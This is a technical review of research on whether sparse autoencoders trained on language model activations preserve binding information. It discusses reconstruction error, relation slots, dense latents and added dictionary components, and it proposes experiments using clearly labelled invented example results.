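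| BatchTopK | 0.573 | 0.619 | 0.584 | 0.619 |
| JumpReLU | 0.572 | 0.604 | 0.582 | 0.630 |
| Matryoshka | 0.560 | 0.610 | 0.607 | 0.624 |

ReLU SAEs, the older type, penalize the latents' values. BatchTopK SAEs fix the average number of active latents per token over a batch, so the number can vary between tokens. Every type scores higher with more active latents. The highest score among the SAEs trained on 500 million tokens is 0.683, from a ReLU SAE that is hardly sparse, with about 1,900 active latents per token.

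RAVEL tests factual recall, so it bears only indirectly on bindings made in context. The model learned in training that Paris is in France, and an SAE can do well with a latent for "France" that is active at "Paris". The question also involves only one city, so the model can't confuse its country with another city's. An SAE could get a perfect score without any latent that records where Alice lives. The scores do indicate that SAEs separate an entity's attributes only partially, even when the facts are familiar.

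Supervision can make latents correspond much more cleanly to kinds of facts. In *AlignSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 on questions about 1,000 made-up people and gave an SAE six reserved latents, or slots, one each for birth city, birth date, university, major, employer and work city. After ordinary training, they added losses that train the SAE to activate the slot that matches the question, keep the slots uncorrelated with its 10,000 other latents, and make the answer predictable from the slots alone.

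At layer 6, the matching slot was the most active of the six on every held-out question and on 91% of questions with new wording. In an ordinary SAE, each of these relations was spread over hundreds or thousands of latents. The slots also affected the model's answers. When Yang and colleagues asked for someone's birth date but added the university slot's direction to the activation, the model named that person's university. Such swaps worked 85% of the time when the direction was added at the best strength.

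The slot for birth city has a single direction, the same for all 1,000 people, so it doesn't directly record whose birth city it is. When adding that direction makes the model name the right person's birthplace, the person's identity must come from elsewhere in the model's state. The failed swaps fit this explanation. In three quarters of them, the model gave the right kind of answer but not the right person's, such as "Geography" when the person's major was physical therapy. When Yang and colleagues added the slot's direction five times as strongly, swaps worked only 23% of the time, but 83% of the failures were still the right kind of answer. The stronger addition apparently preserved the type of question but obscured which person it was about.

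A slot's value could still differ from person to person and so identify them. Training encourages this, because a small network has to predict the exact answer from the six values. But in Yang and colleagues' comparison of training schedules, the loss on that prediction was about 3.4 with the full schedule. In natural-log units, that is a geometric mean probability of about 3% for the right answer. Whatever information the slots held about the person was therefore far from enough to predict the answer.

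Giving each combination of person and relation its own slot would take 6,000 slots for this dataset. That might be practical for a fixed list of people, but not for a prompt that can pair any name with any city.

A second task came closer to testing binding in context. The prompt contained short profiles and a question such as "Who is the classmate of the mentor of Barbara?", and the model had to name the mentor and then the classmate. The "mentor" slot was the most active when the model produced the first name and the "classmate" slot when it produced the second, with 100% accuracy. The tokens at which each slot is active therefore show the order of the two relations, but not who Barbara's mentor is. A list of active slots for the whole text would not show even the order, because "the mentor of the classmate" involves the same two slots.

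Spatial relations are another case in which knowing what is present isn't enough. Zhou (2026), in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, studied how models that take images and text judge safety on construction sites. Zhou made 355 pairs of images in which the same worker stands near an excavator in one and far from it in the other. Zhou also trained SAEs on activations of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from about 45,000 images, then looked for latents that detect the worker, the excavator and the distance between them. The scores are the probability that a latent or linear probe ranks a random positive image above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing:

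| What the latent or probe detects | Best single latent | Best linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| A worker | 0.857 | 1.000 |
| An excavator | 0.826 | 0.999 |
| Whether the worker is near the excavator | 0.548 | 0.823 |

The relation is also harder for the probe, but that explains only part of the difference. The best latents for the worker and the excavator achieve 71% and 65% of the probe's advantage over guessing, compared with only 15% for the best relation latent.

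The experiment provides only limited evidence about binding, for two reasons. First, the relation probe scored only 0.521 on unedited photographs, so it may have relied on something peculiar to the edited images, which an SAE trained mostly on ordinary photographs was unlikely to learn. Second, each edited image contains only one worker and one excavator, so the model has to represent how far apart they are, but not which worker is near which machine.

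### Bindings spread over several latents

Zhou concludes that many latents carry the relation together. More generally, defenders of SAEs can reply to any low single-latent score that the SAE still captures a binding that is spread over several latents. This can be true of the reconstruction, as it is in the small transformer that answers questions about made-up facts.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, found that groups of latents can also give better control than single ones. They ran Gemma-2-2B on short prompts and selected the most active latents at each layer. They linked latents in neighboring layers whose activity rose and fell together across the prompt, and discarded latents active on more than 1% of ordinary text. The remaining connected groups included some for countries, such as China, and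 relations, such as "capital city".

They then asked the model about one country while switching off its module and amplifying another's. With China's module replaced by Nigeria's, for example, the model answered "English" when asked for China's language. The table shows how often such changes worked on questions about countries, compared with changing only the single most influential latent:

| What they changed | Modules | Single latents |
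|---|---|---|
| Country | 96% | 83% |
| Relation | 93% | 83% |
| Both | 90% | 75% |

In these experiments, the SAEs' outputs replaced the model's activations at each layer, so the latents contained enough information to answer the questions. But the questions again test facts from training, and each is about one country. Each module stands for a country or a relation, not for the connection between the two. If the modules for China, Nigeria, capital and language were all active at the same token, the list of active modules wouldn't show whether the text concerned China's capital and Nigeria's language or the reverse. Grouping more latents under "China" makes the list more reliable, but it still doesn't show which relation goes with which country.

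A low single-latent score may also reflect a real loss. Zhou's SAEs explained 80% to 84% of the variance, and the near-or-far signal could be in the unexplained remainder. The benchmark results raise the same possibility, because the selection method could choose many latents and still did worse than with neurons. Mueller and colleagues' framework requires a mapping that can be undone exactly, and an SAE satisfies this only if its reconstruction error is kept as a separate part. Copying latents from another run would then not change any part of the pointer that is in the error.

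A binding spread across several latents is less useful the more latents it takes. The binding is already spread across the original neurons, so an SAE that needs hundreds of latents to represent it makes it little easier to read. Researchers may also have to find the relevant latents again for each SAE. Ghosh and colleagues compared BatchTopK SAEs trained on 50 million and 500 million tokens and could closely match only 29% of the latents, although the SAEs' RAVEL scores differed by no more than 0.02.

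Researchers could find out which explanation is right by training linear probes for the same binding on the original activations, the reconstructions and small sets of latents, then testing them on new names. If the reconstruction probe matches the original-activation probe but the probes on small sets of latents do much worse, the SAE has kept the binding and spread it across many latents. If the reconstruction probe does worse than the original-activation probe, at least some of the readable signal is in the reconstruction error.

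## What the reconstruction error contains

Adding the reconstruction error back restores the original activation, including any binding information that the SAE lost. But finding binding information in the error doesn't prove that the reconstruction lacks it. If an SAE shrinks the tag at "London" to half its length, the reconstruction contains one half and the error contains the other, and a probe could read whose city it is from either. Most research on the error isn't about binding, but it indicates how systematic the error is and how much a model depends on it.

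### How much of the error is predictable

Engels and colleagues used linear regression to predict SAE errors from the original activations. They ran public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B on about 247,000 activations, leaving out the first 200 tokens of each passage because early tokens are easier to reconstruct. They fitted the regressions on 150,000 of these activations and tested them on the rest.

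The first regression predicts the squared length of the error, one number per token. It explained 70% to 95% of the variance, depending on the SAE. In a comparison on Gemma 2 9B, it predicted the error's length better than the token's identity, the activation's length or the model's loss did, except in the first few layers, where token identity did better. So the large errors don't simply occur on a fixed set of difficult words.

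A second regression predicts the whole error vector, including its direction. Its score on the Gemma 2 SAEs ranged from 15% to 72%, and it was lower for wider dictionaries and for SAEs with more active latents. Shi and colleagues point out that the score averages over the activation's coordinates, whose variances can differ greatly, so a score of 50% doesn't mean that the regression explains half of the total error.

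Engels and colleagues ruled out shrinkage as the whole problem. The reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the activations, but if that were the only problem, the predicted error would point in the same direction as the activation. The cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.5, where identical directions would give 1.

They also found that large SAEs mostly fail on the same tokens as small ones. Multiplying a small SAE's squared error on each token by a constant predicted a larger SAE's squared error well. If the difficult tokens include attributes in long lists, a wider dictionary may do little to preserve binding information. This is a guess, because Engels and colleagues didn't sort the tokens by what the model had to keep track of.

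Finally, they added the predicted error to the reconstruction and measured what was still unexplained, which they call nonlinear error. In the two middle layers they studied most closely, its share of the activation's variance stayed about the same as the dictionary grew, provided that the number of active latents stayed fixed. In other layers it fell somewhat. The total error did shrink with width. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 active latents, their fitted curve for a dictionary of $M$ latents is

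$$\text{FVU}(M) = 0.186 + 2.708\,M^{-0.317}.$$

This gives an FVU of about 0.31 for 16,384 latents and 0.22 for a million, and it never falls below 0.186. Shi and colleagues caution that this lower limit is extrapolated from the widths tested, so it doesn't prove that part of the error is irreducible.

### Where a lost tag would go

"Linear" describes only how the error relates to the activation. It doesn't describe how the model computed the lost information or what it uses it for. To explain the two kinds of error, Engels and colleagues propose that the error has three sources:

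$$x - \hat{x} = \text{missing features} + \text{dense part} + \text{introduced error}.$$

Missing features are directions for which the dictionary has no latent. The dense part is whatever in the activation isn't a sparse sum of directions, such as noise. Introduced error comes from mistakes in representing the features the SAE did learn. They hypothesize that linear error is mostly missing features and the dense part, and that nonlinear error is mostly introduced error.

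They checked this on artificial data, treating an SAE's reconstructions as activations so that they knew every feature. They then deleted some latents and added known amounts of noise. Their estimates of the dense part and the introduced error correlated at 0.98 and 0.90 with the noise they had added to imitate each one. The method worked less well on sums of random vectors, so it depends on real features being arranged somewhat like an SAE's latents.

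A lost binding tag could fall under any of the three headings. It is a missing feature if the dictionary has no latent for it. It might belong to the dense part if the model creates new tags for every text. If the dictionary has a latent for the tag, but that latent activates too weakly or sometimes not at all, the loss is introduced error.

Suppose the tag is a component along one direction, with value +1 at the first city and −1 at the second. If the SAE always drops it, the error in that direction is the tag itself. A linear regression can predict the tag perfectly, so that error is entirely linear. If the SAE instead drops the tag on a random half of the tokens, the best linear prediction is half the tag, which explains only half of the error's variance in that direction. The other half counts as nonlinear, even though all of this error comes from dropping the tag.

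The result on the error's length is even less informative about binding. Dropping +1 and dropping −1 leave errors of equal length, so a regression could predict the length perfectly without distinguishing Alice's city from Bob's.

The differences Engels and colleagues measured between the two kinds of error are also fairly small. They chose an SAE whose linear and nonlinear errors were about equally large, then trained a new SAE on each. The FVU was 0.54 for the linear part and 0.59 for the nonlinear part. The latents trained on the linear part scored about 5 percentage points higher on interpretability, measured by how well a language model could predict from a short description where each latent was active.

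Choosing the active latents with a slower search for each activation, while keeping the same dictionary, lowered the total FVU by 3% to 5% but hardly changed the nonlinear error. If nonlinear error came mainly from activating the wrong latents, a better search should have reduced it more.

Some of the linear error seems to consist of features that an SAE could learn from more suitable text. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compares the general-purpose *Gemma Scope* SAEs with SAEs trained on clinical text. On clinical text, the specialized SAEs left a smaller error, and less of it was linearly predictable. A similar experiment could train an SAE on text full of people and their attributes. If the tags then survived reconstruction, their rarity in ordinary text would be a likely reason that general-purpose SAEs lose them.

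Both the linear and nonlinear parts of the error affect the model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues added either part back to the reconstruction in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the model recovered loss roughly in proportion to that part's size, with perhaps slightly more than expected from the linear part. But this result is an average over ordinary text, so all the binding tags could be in one part without changing it much.

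### Whether SAE errors are worse than random ones

In 2024, Wes Gurnee reported that SAE errors in GPT-2 Small are unusually harmful. Replacing residual-stream activations with their reconstructions changed the model's next-token probabilities 2.2 to 4.5 times as much, measured by KL divergence, as replacing them with random points at the same distance from the originals. The gap remained when Gurnee replaced the activation at only one token, so it didn't come from errors accumulating across the text.

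This is what we would expect if SAEs systematically dropped something the model needs, such as binding. But a random vector is a very weak baseline, because activations vary much more in some directions than in others, while random noise spreads evenly over all of them, including many that hardly affect the output.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, used a fairer comparison. They took two other activations, subtracted one from the other, and moved the original activation in the resulting direction. These perturbations generally had effects close to those of SAE errors. The effects were nearly the same in layer 6, but results varied considerably between layers, which they leave unexplained. Earlier work had moved the activation directly toward another one, but they avoided this because it also subtracts part of the original, which does extra damage.

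On average, SAE errors in GPT-2 Small seem about as harmful as ordinary differences between activations. They could still be much more harmful to binding, since these averages also come from ordinary text.

The fairer comparison can itself damage binding. If one of the two activations comes from the first city in a list and the other from the second, their difference includes the difference between the tags, and adding it could make the model mix up the cities. Researchers could run the control twice, once with the full difference and once after removing its component in the binding subspace. If an SAE's errors reduce selection (the probability of the right city, given that the model names a listed one) much more than the second version does, they probably damage binding in particular.

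### Errors in a circuit for verb agreement

Subject-verb agreement provides stronger evidence that a model uses the error. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method for tracing which SAE latents cause a particular behavior. The method keeps each reconstruction error as a separate "error node", so researchers can remove it or copy it from another run.

One task in *Sparse Feature Circuits* is to predict the verb after a relative clause. "The girl that the assistants hate" should continue with "goes", because the verb has to match "girl" and not the nearer noun "assistants". This resembles binding because the model has to choose between two nouns by their roles. According to the summary on the project page, the model detects whether the subject is singular or plural, detects the start of the phrase that modifies it, and then activates latents that promote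 one form of the verb.

*RelP* (2025), which finds such circuits by a different method, reports that removing the error nodes on the residual stream severely disrupts subject-verb agreement. Removing those on the outputs of attention and feed-forward sublayers disrupts it less.

Another group of researchers then investigated what these errors contribute in Gemma 2 2B, using *Gemma Scope* SAEs. They measured faithfulness, defined as

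$$F = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the model's preference for the right verb form over the wrong one. $M$ is the intact model, $C$ is the altered model, and $\varnothing$ is a model in which every latent and error has its average value. A score of 1 means that the alteration did no harm on balance, and 0 means that the model does no better than with the averages.

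The ratio can become extreme when the intact model barely prefers the right verb, because the denominator is then close to zero. The researchers therefore kept only the 16,433 of the 50,538 sentences in which the preference was strong. For a sample circuit of about 1,000 items, this lowered the average faithfulness from 0.83 to 0.53. The circuit worked on about half of the sentences and failed almost completely on the other half, which the average did not show.

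The main experiment replaced the residual-stream errors at the last token ("hate" in the example) with their averages, in every layer but the last two. Faithfulness fell to 0.13. Restoring about 25 of the most important latents in layers 18 and 19 to their normal values raised it to between 0.75 and 0.85, depending on the version of the experiment. So most of the damage goes through a few latents that the SAEs had learned, including one for a plural subject. The model apparently needs the errors in earlier layers to compute these latents.

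No single layer's error was responsible. When the researchers removed the errors from eight consecutive layers at a time, faithfulness fell most for layers 11 to 18, to about 0.3. In this circuit, attention brings the subject's number to the last token only at about layer 16. Some of the earlier errors in this range may therefore help the model find the right noun, while later ones may contain the number it has already retrieved. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these roles.

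This result also doesn't show that the errors contain information about which noun the verb agrees with. The sentences include "The girls that the assistants hate", where both nouns are plural, so a model that picked the wrong one would still get the verb right. It would be useful to compare sentences whose nouns match in number with sentences whose nouns differ. If removing the errors mainly hurt performance on the second group, the errors would probably contain something like binding. If it hurt both equally, the SAEs might be losing the information that a noun is plural.

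### Why the model needs those errors

The researchers first hypothesized that the model assembles a feature such as "plural subject" over several layers. An SAE trained on one layer might capture the finished feature but miss the earlier, unfinished versions, which would then end up in the error. The results of the restoration experiment fit this hypothesis, but they could also mean that the latents in layers 18 and 19 depend on complete features that the earlier SAEs missed.

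The researchers doubted this second explanation because it would require about a dozen SAEs in a row to miss the same features of a very common construction. But this is less surprising given that the SAEs all have similar training objectives, so a signal too small to be assigned a latent in one layer may well be too small in the next. Theory predicts this for a weak binding tag, however common it is.

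They also considered whether the errors might contain an old, redundant mechanism that the model had mostly replaced during training, but removing a backup should not do so much damage.

A commenter on the work suggested a more mundane possibility, that the errors keep activations within the range later layers normally receive but carry no information about the particular sentence. Removing them would then make the later layers malfunction on any sentence.

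The researchers had evidence against the explanation that the errors only keep activations normal. When they copied errors from a sentence whose subject had the opposite grammatical number, the model shifted toward the other verb form. Errors with only that effect would not favor a particular verb form. The commenter agreed that this made the explanation much weaker, but the errors could carry number information and also keep activations normal.

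*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) provides related evidence from layer 1 of GPT-2 Small. Real activations there sit on a plateau, meaning that small changes to them hardly affect the final layer. Activations built from other latents, matched to the originals for frequency and strength, have much less of a plateau. Choosing latents with realistic angles between them reduced this difference but did not eliminate it. The combination of latents therefore matters as well as the individual latents, and a model may indeed respond abnormally to unnatural combinations. But the SAE's reconstruction error explained very little of the difference from real activations, which counts against the commenter's suggestion, at least in that early layer.

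The commenter also proposed adding back only the linear or only the nonlinear part of the error in the verb task. If the linear part restored the right answers, the SAEs might be missing a short signal spread over several dimensions. The test would be informative, although a tag that the SAE drops only some of the time would be partly in the linear error and partly in the nonlinear error.

### Signals that are active on many tokens

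If a model reuses its tags, a "second pair" signal could be present in a large share of text. It might then seem a poor fit for a dictionary whose latents are supposed to be mostly off. But SAEs do learn many latents that are active on more than 10% of tokens, which researchers call dense latents. (They are part of the reconstruction, unlike the dense part of the error that Engels and colleagues describe.)

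Dense latents must reflect something in the model's activations, although some researchers have treated them as a training defect. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested this by removing the directions that dense latents occupy in layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and training a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned far fewer dense latents. Removing the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents didn't have this effect.

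Many of these latents come in pairs that point in opposite directions, so each pair covers one line. Some track how far a token is from the start of the text, paragraph or sentence. Dai and colleagues found that an entity's place in a list is almost unrelated to its token position, so these position latents aren't a substitute for order tags.

Sun and colleagues call another group "context-binding" latents. In one text, a pair in layer 12 seemed to distinguish facts about a casino from the search for a buyer. In another, the same pair seemed to distinguish healthcare from a press conference. To test this, they increased the activation of one latent in a pair, let the model continue the text, and had a language model judge which latent's examples the continuation resembled. The judge was undecided in 2% to 5% of cases for the best-scoring pairs when the examples came from the same text, but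 in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts.

This is evidence that an SAE can learn a direction whose meaning changes with the context, as a tag's does. But the latents seem to track which topic is active, which requires much less information than recording which of several cities belongs to Bob. Sun and colleagues say that their results don't prove a binding mechanism, and they could explain less than half of the dense latents.

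### How to measure binding in the error

No published study appears to have measured the binding error ratio, which compares the FVU inside the binding subspace with the overall FVU. Delisle and Tan's measurement outside the dominant direction comes closest, and researchers could make a similar measurement for binding.

**Finding the subspace.** Researchers could start with gemma-2-2b-it and texts about two people and two cities, then move to longer lists. They would first average the activations at each place in the list, using texts in which every name and city occurs equally often in every place. If the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the differences between these averages, then $P = UU^\top$ projects onto the subspace.

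They would then have to check that the model uses this subspace for binding. If it does, swapping the components at two cities, in texts with new names, should make the model swap its answers. This check is needed because the subspace might reflect only the order of mention, which Dai and colleagues also found in lists where nothing was bound.

The ratio of the subspace FVU to the overall FVU may not show that a tag was lost if the subspace also contains information about the cities. Suppose the variance in the subspace is 4, with 1 from the tag and 3 from the city's identity. An SAE that loses the whole tag and keeps everything else has an FVU of 0.25 in the subspace. If its overall FVU is also 0.25, the ratio is 1 even though the SAE has lost all of the tag.

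Averaging separates the two. Let $\mu_k$ be the average activation at the $k$th city, $\hat{\mu}_k$ the average reconstruction there, and $\mu$ and $\hat{\mu}$ the averages over all places. The share of the tag that the SAE consistently loses is

$$\frac{\sum_k \|P[(\mu_k-\mu)-(\hat{\mu}_k-\hat{\mu})]\|^2}{\sum_k \|P(\mu_k-\mu)\|^2}.$$

In the example this measure is 1, as it should be, but it understates irregular losses. If the SAE drops the tag on a random half of the tokens, the average tag shrinks by half and the formula gives only 0.25, so researchers should report both measures.

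The overall FVU should be computed on the same tokens, with the dominant direction left out. It would also help to measure the loss in directions that have as little variance as the tag but are unrelated to binding. If an SAE loses 60% of the tag and 60% of these other signals, it reconstructs weak signals poorly in general.

**Testing the effect on answers.** Two substitutions would show whether the lost binding explains the model's mistakes:

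$$\hat{x} + P(x-\hat{x}) \qquad \text{and} \qquad x - P(x-\hat{x}).$$

The first is the reconstruction with the error in the binding subspace repaired. The second is the original activation with only that error introduced. The invented results below show the probability of choosing the right one of two cities:

| Activations | If lost binding is the cause | If the damage is elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
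| Original | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Reconstruction | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Reconstruction with binding repaired | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| Original with only the binding error | 0.68 | 0.97 |

Repairing a random subspace with the same number of dimensions should make little difference. If repairing the binding subspace doesn't help but introducing the reconstruction error in that subspace does harm, the SAE has probably also damaged another necessary signal, such as the name in the question.

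Training probes on the error is a less reliable shortcut. The researchers who studied the verb task also trained probes on statements attributed to Alice or Bob about which country a city is in. Their probes read combinations of two facts, such as who is speaking and whether the statement is true, more accurately from the error than from the reconstruction. This is weak evidence that SAEs push combinations into the error, because the probes also read single facts more accurately from the error, and its advantage over the full activations disappeared when the researchers used a better training method on other datasets.

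The procedure works best for order tags. For the names stored at attributes, researchers would have to estimate a separate, probably larger subspace and again test it on names they hadn't used to find it.

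## Dictionaries with added parts for what sparse features leave out

Researchers can also study what an SAE misses by adding a part designed to capture it. If the reconstruction improves, the original SAE had missed something. But the added part also increases the number of parameters or active values per token, and a larger SAE might have captured the same thing, so the improvement means little without a control for capacity.

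### Terms for combinations of latents

Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, proposes that activations encode how concepts combine as well as which ones are present, and that SAEs mostly miss the combinations. "Surprise" with "birthday" suggests joy, for example, while "surprise" with "diagnosis" suggests anxiety. To capture this, Claflin adds two terms to the SAE's reconstruction:

$$\hat{x} = \underbrace{W_{\text{dec}}f + b_{\text{dec}}}_{\text{ordinary SAE}} + \underbrace{Wf + b}_{\text{linear term}} + \underbrace{g\Big(\sum_{i<j} (v_i f_i)(v_j f_j)\Big)}_{\text{product term}}.$$

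Here $f_i$ is the value of latent $i$, and $v_i$ is a list of 300 learned numbers for that latent. The product term multiplies the two lists entry by entry for every pair of active latents. A small network $g$ then turns the result into a vector with as many entries as the activation.

Claflin trained all the parts together on layer 16 of OpenLLaMA-3B, with 50,000 latents and 1,024 of them active per token. The reconstruction error was 0.162, compared with 0.275 for an ordinary SAE. Substituting the reconstructions into the model also changed its output probabilities about half as much as the ordinary SAE's did, measured by KL divergence.

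Almost all of this gain came from the linear term. The linear term alone reduced the divergence by 50.9%, while the product term alone reduced it by 8.6%. Together they reduced it by 51.9%, so adding the product term to the linear term contributed only one more percentage point. This is weak support for the idea that SAEs mainly lack interactions between features.

The gain from the linear term is also surprising, because the term has the same form as the decoder. If both read the same latents, then $W_{\text{dec}}f + Wf = (W_{\text{dec}} + W)f$, and a single decoder could produce the same output. The gain would then have to come from differences in training. The ordinary SAE may not have finished learning, since Claflin used only 5 million training tokens. Claflin also suggests that the linear term may capture combinations that a much larger SAE could learn.

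The controls don't settle this. The added terms hold about a third of the system's 496 million parameters, so an ordinary SAE of the same total size would have about 74,000 latents. The comparison doesn't include one. Claflin did try a second SAE on the first one's errors in an earlier version that trained the parts one after the other, apparently without a significant improvement. But the paper also mentions an ordinary SAE with 50,000 latents whose error of 0.136 is lower than the joint model's. That SAE may have had a different sparsity or more training, but the size of the gain clearly depends a lot on the baseline.

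A more basic limit for binding is that both added terms are calculated from the latents alone. If the latents at "London" have the same values whether Alice or Bob lives there, the added terms are also the same and can't restore the difference. Products don't help with order either, since "duck" times "capybara" is the same number whichever animal is on top. Training the parts together could change the latents so that they record the binding, but then an ordinary decoder could probably use it as well.

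In Claflin's behavioral test of formality and emotion, changing one component of the product term shifted the model's preferences among four groups of words, such as words that are both casual and emotional. The shifts differed from the sum of a formality effect and an emotion effect (p = 0.027). This is some evidence that the two properties interact, but the test involved no entities whose attributes the model could confuse.

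### Letting dense signals skip the dictionary

An added part that reads the activation directly doesn't have this limit. Deng, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, put a small linear path beside the SAE:

$$\hat{x} = UVx + \hat{x}_{\text{sparse}}.$$

The matrix $V$ reduces the activation to 24 numbers, and $U$ expands them back to full size. All 24 can be active on every token. The idea is that some of the activation is useful to the model but not sparse, and that ordinary SAEs represent it badly, using latents that are active much of the time.

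On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the path reduced the number of these dense latents by up to 84%. Small sets of latents also identified concepts better, and changing them removed a concept more precisely. Deng, Jin and colleagues compared the designs at matched sparsity, which controls for capacity only if the sparsity count includes the path's 24 numbers. The path adds very few weights, only as many as 24 extra latents would, but an ordinary SAE would need 24 more active latents per token to pass on as many numbers.

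Removing the directions the path had absorbed multiplied the model's next-token loss by 7.5, while removing the 24 directions with the most variance multiplied it by only 2.8. The two sets of directions are nearly identical, so the small differences between them seem to matter a great deal. We would expect this if the path had picked up weak but important signals, which could include binding tags.

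There is more direct evidence that the path carries the topic of the text. Without the absorbed part, accuracy at classifying the topics of exam questions fell from 98.7% to chance, while removing 2,048 topic-related latents from an ordinary SAE hardly changed accuracy. This fits Sun and colleagues' finding that some dense latents track the topic, but it isn't evidence about bindings.

The path's 24 dimensions are enough to hold order tags, since the differences between tags for 20 groups span at most 19 dimensions. But training on squared error favors the directions that vary most, and the path mainly learned the top principal components and a few outlier dimensions. It would probably not learn a tag that accounts for 1% of the variance. The path could still help preserve tags indirectly if it freed latents that the SAE then used for them.

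The bypass Delisle and Tan tested is a simpler version of this idea, since it routes only the dominant direction around the SAE. It passes on one extra number for that direction in addition to the SAE's 64 active latents. Delisle and Tan cut the active latents to 63 to check whether the extra number explained the lower error on everything else. The bypass kept 99.4% of its gain in Qwen-2.5-7B and 68% to 80% of its much smaller gains in three other models.

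Most of the gain comes from freeing latents. On the few tokens with huge activations, the ordinary SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen used about 63 of their 64 active latents on directions at least slightly aligned with the dominant direction. Ordinary tokens also benefited, and they account for about 84% of GPT-2's improvement. Their improvement matters for binding because a word like "London" is normally an ordinary token.

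Their behavioral test comes closer to binding than most. They looked for five latents that control whether the model prefers "is" or "are". Copying these latents from a sentence with a different subject had to switch the verb, while copying them from a sentence in which only some other noun had changed had to leave it alone. The latents therefore had to follow the subject's number and not just any noun's. The table shows the success rates in percent:

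| Model | Ordinary SAE | Same SAE, choosing only latents not aligned with the dominant direction | SAE with bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0 | 9.0 | 7.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0 | 31.9 | 37.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0 | 4.2 | 2.0 |

The middle column uses the same reconstructions as the first, so most of the improvement came from choosing better latents rather than from anything the bypass recovered. Qwen had by far the largest fall in reconstruction error but the lowest success rate. In Gemma-2-2B, the success rate was 64% to 65% with every method.

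### Predicting a token from its context

Binding relates tokens to one another, but an SAE encodes each token separately. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2026) examines the assumptions behind this. An SAE's loss is a sum over tokens, with no term that connects them. The sparsity penalty can be read as a prior belief that the latents at one token are independent of those at every other token, and that each token needs about the same number of them.

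Real activations fit this prior poorly. Lubana and colleagues found that up to 80% of the variance in an activation lies in the space spanned by the activations of the previous 500 tokens. Activations also occupy more dimensions as a text goes on. A mistaken prior doesn't make binding impossible to represent, since the same latent can still be active at both "Bob" and "London", but nothing in the loss encourages this.

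Their alternative splits the activation at token $t$ into a part that the context predicts and a part that is new:

$$x_t \approx D\,(z_{\text{pred},t} + z_{\text{new},t}).$$

An attention layer computes the predictable code by comparing the current token with the earlier ones and averaging their codes, giving more weight to better matches. An ordinary TopK or BatchTopK encoder then encodes what is left, and only this new code has to be sparse.

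This design hardly changes the overall error. On web text, it explained 79% of the variance in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the same as a BatchTopK SAE. On stories, it explained 73%, compared with 72% for the SAE. The predictable code can have any number of active entries, but any extra capacity this gives didn't improve reconstruction much. In practice, the code varies along only about 20 to 30 dimensions. A model with only the predictable part explained 40% of the variance on web text, so that part can't replace the sparse code.

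Different information becomes easy to find. The predictable code follows slow changes in the text, such as the events of a story. In chat transcripts, it separates the user's words from the assistant's much more clearly than ordinary SAE latents do. The code therefore contains information about who said what, though there are only two possible speakers and each speaks for long stretches.

An earlier version of the paper, *Priors in Time* (2025), reports the only test of any of these designs on a structure that exists only in the prompt. The researchers assigned familiar words such as "apple" and "car" to the nodes of a made-up graph, then gave Gemma-2-2B a 500-token random walk along its edges. With enough context, the model predicts neighboring words in the graph, and its activations form a map of the graph. This map was clear in the predictable code but only partly visible in ordinary SAE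 latents.

They also edited the codes at the last token, replacing the current node with another. Editing the predictable code changed the model's next-word predictions as the graph would suggest for four of the nine nodes. No other code allowed such edits.

This resembles binding because the model can't have learned in training that "apple" is next to "car". But the task unfairly favors the predictable code. In a random walk, the words just before "apple" are mostly its neighbors and their neighbors, so averaging the recent past would give nearby nodes similar codes and produce something like a map. The successful edits are better evidence, although editing failed for more than half of the nodes. The task also doesn't require the model to pick the one attribute that belongs to a given entity.

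*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses another way to connect tokens, starting from a BatchTopK encoding of each token and learning a separate timescale for each feature. A slowly changing feature could suit a topic or a speaker, but a feature for "second pair" has to be active at "Bob" and "London" and then turn off a few words later, when the feature for "third pair" turns on.

### Whether the added parts carry bindings

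No published test appears to show that any of these added parts carries bindings. Lower error isn't enough, because a part that improves everything a little will usually improve binding a little too. The better test is whether the model selects the right attribute more often at the same overall error. Here are invented results for a text with two people:

| Reconstruction | FVU | Selection |
|---|---|---|
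| Ordinary SAE | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Larger ordinary SAE | 0.15 | 0.78 |
| SAE with added part A | 0.15 | 0.78 |
| SAE with added part B | 0.15 | 0.93 |

Part A helps only as much as a larger dictionary would. Part B recovers something that selection depends on. To check that this something is the binding, researchers could swap only the added part's output between "Paris" and "London", within the binding subspace. If that output carries the tags, the model should move toward the swapped answers.

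The design that separates predictable from new information is the easiest place to start, since it already has about the same error as an ordinary SAE. It needs an extra check because its attention layer can look up information in the text itself. At the end of a question about Bob, the model's activation may hold only a pointer to his city. The added layer could use that pointer to find "London" and write it into the reconstruction, so the model would answer correctly without doing its own lookup. Training on squared error discourages this but may not prevent it. Measuring the error at that token, in the directions that encode the city's name, would show whether it happens.

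An added part that passed these tests might still be hard to interpret. When Claflin looked for the text that most activated components of the product term, the results were mostly words like "that" and closing parentheses. A dense path is also hard to interpret because its 24 numbers have no assigned meanings. Supervised relation slots are easier to interpret, but their failed swaps showed that a slot can encode the relation without encoding the person.
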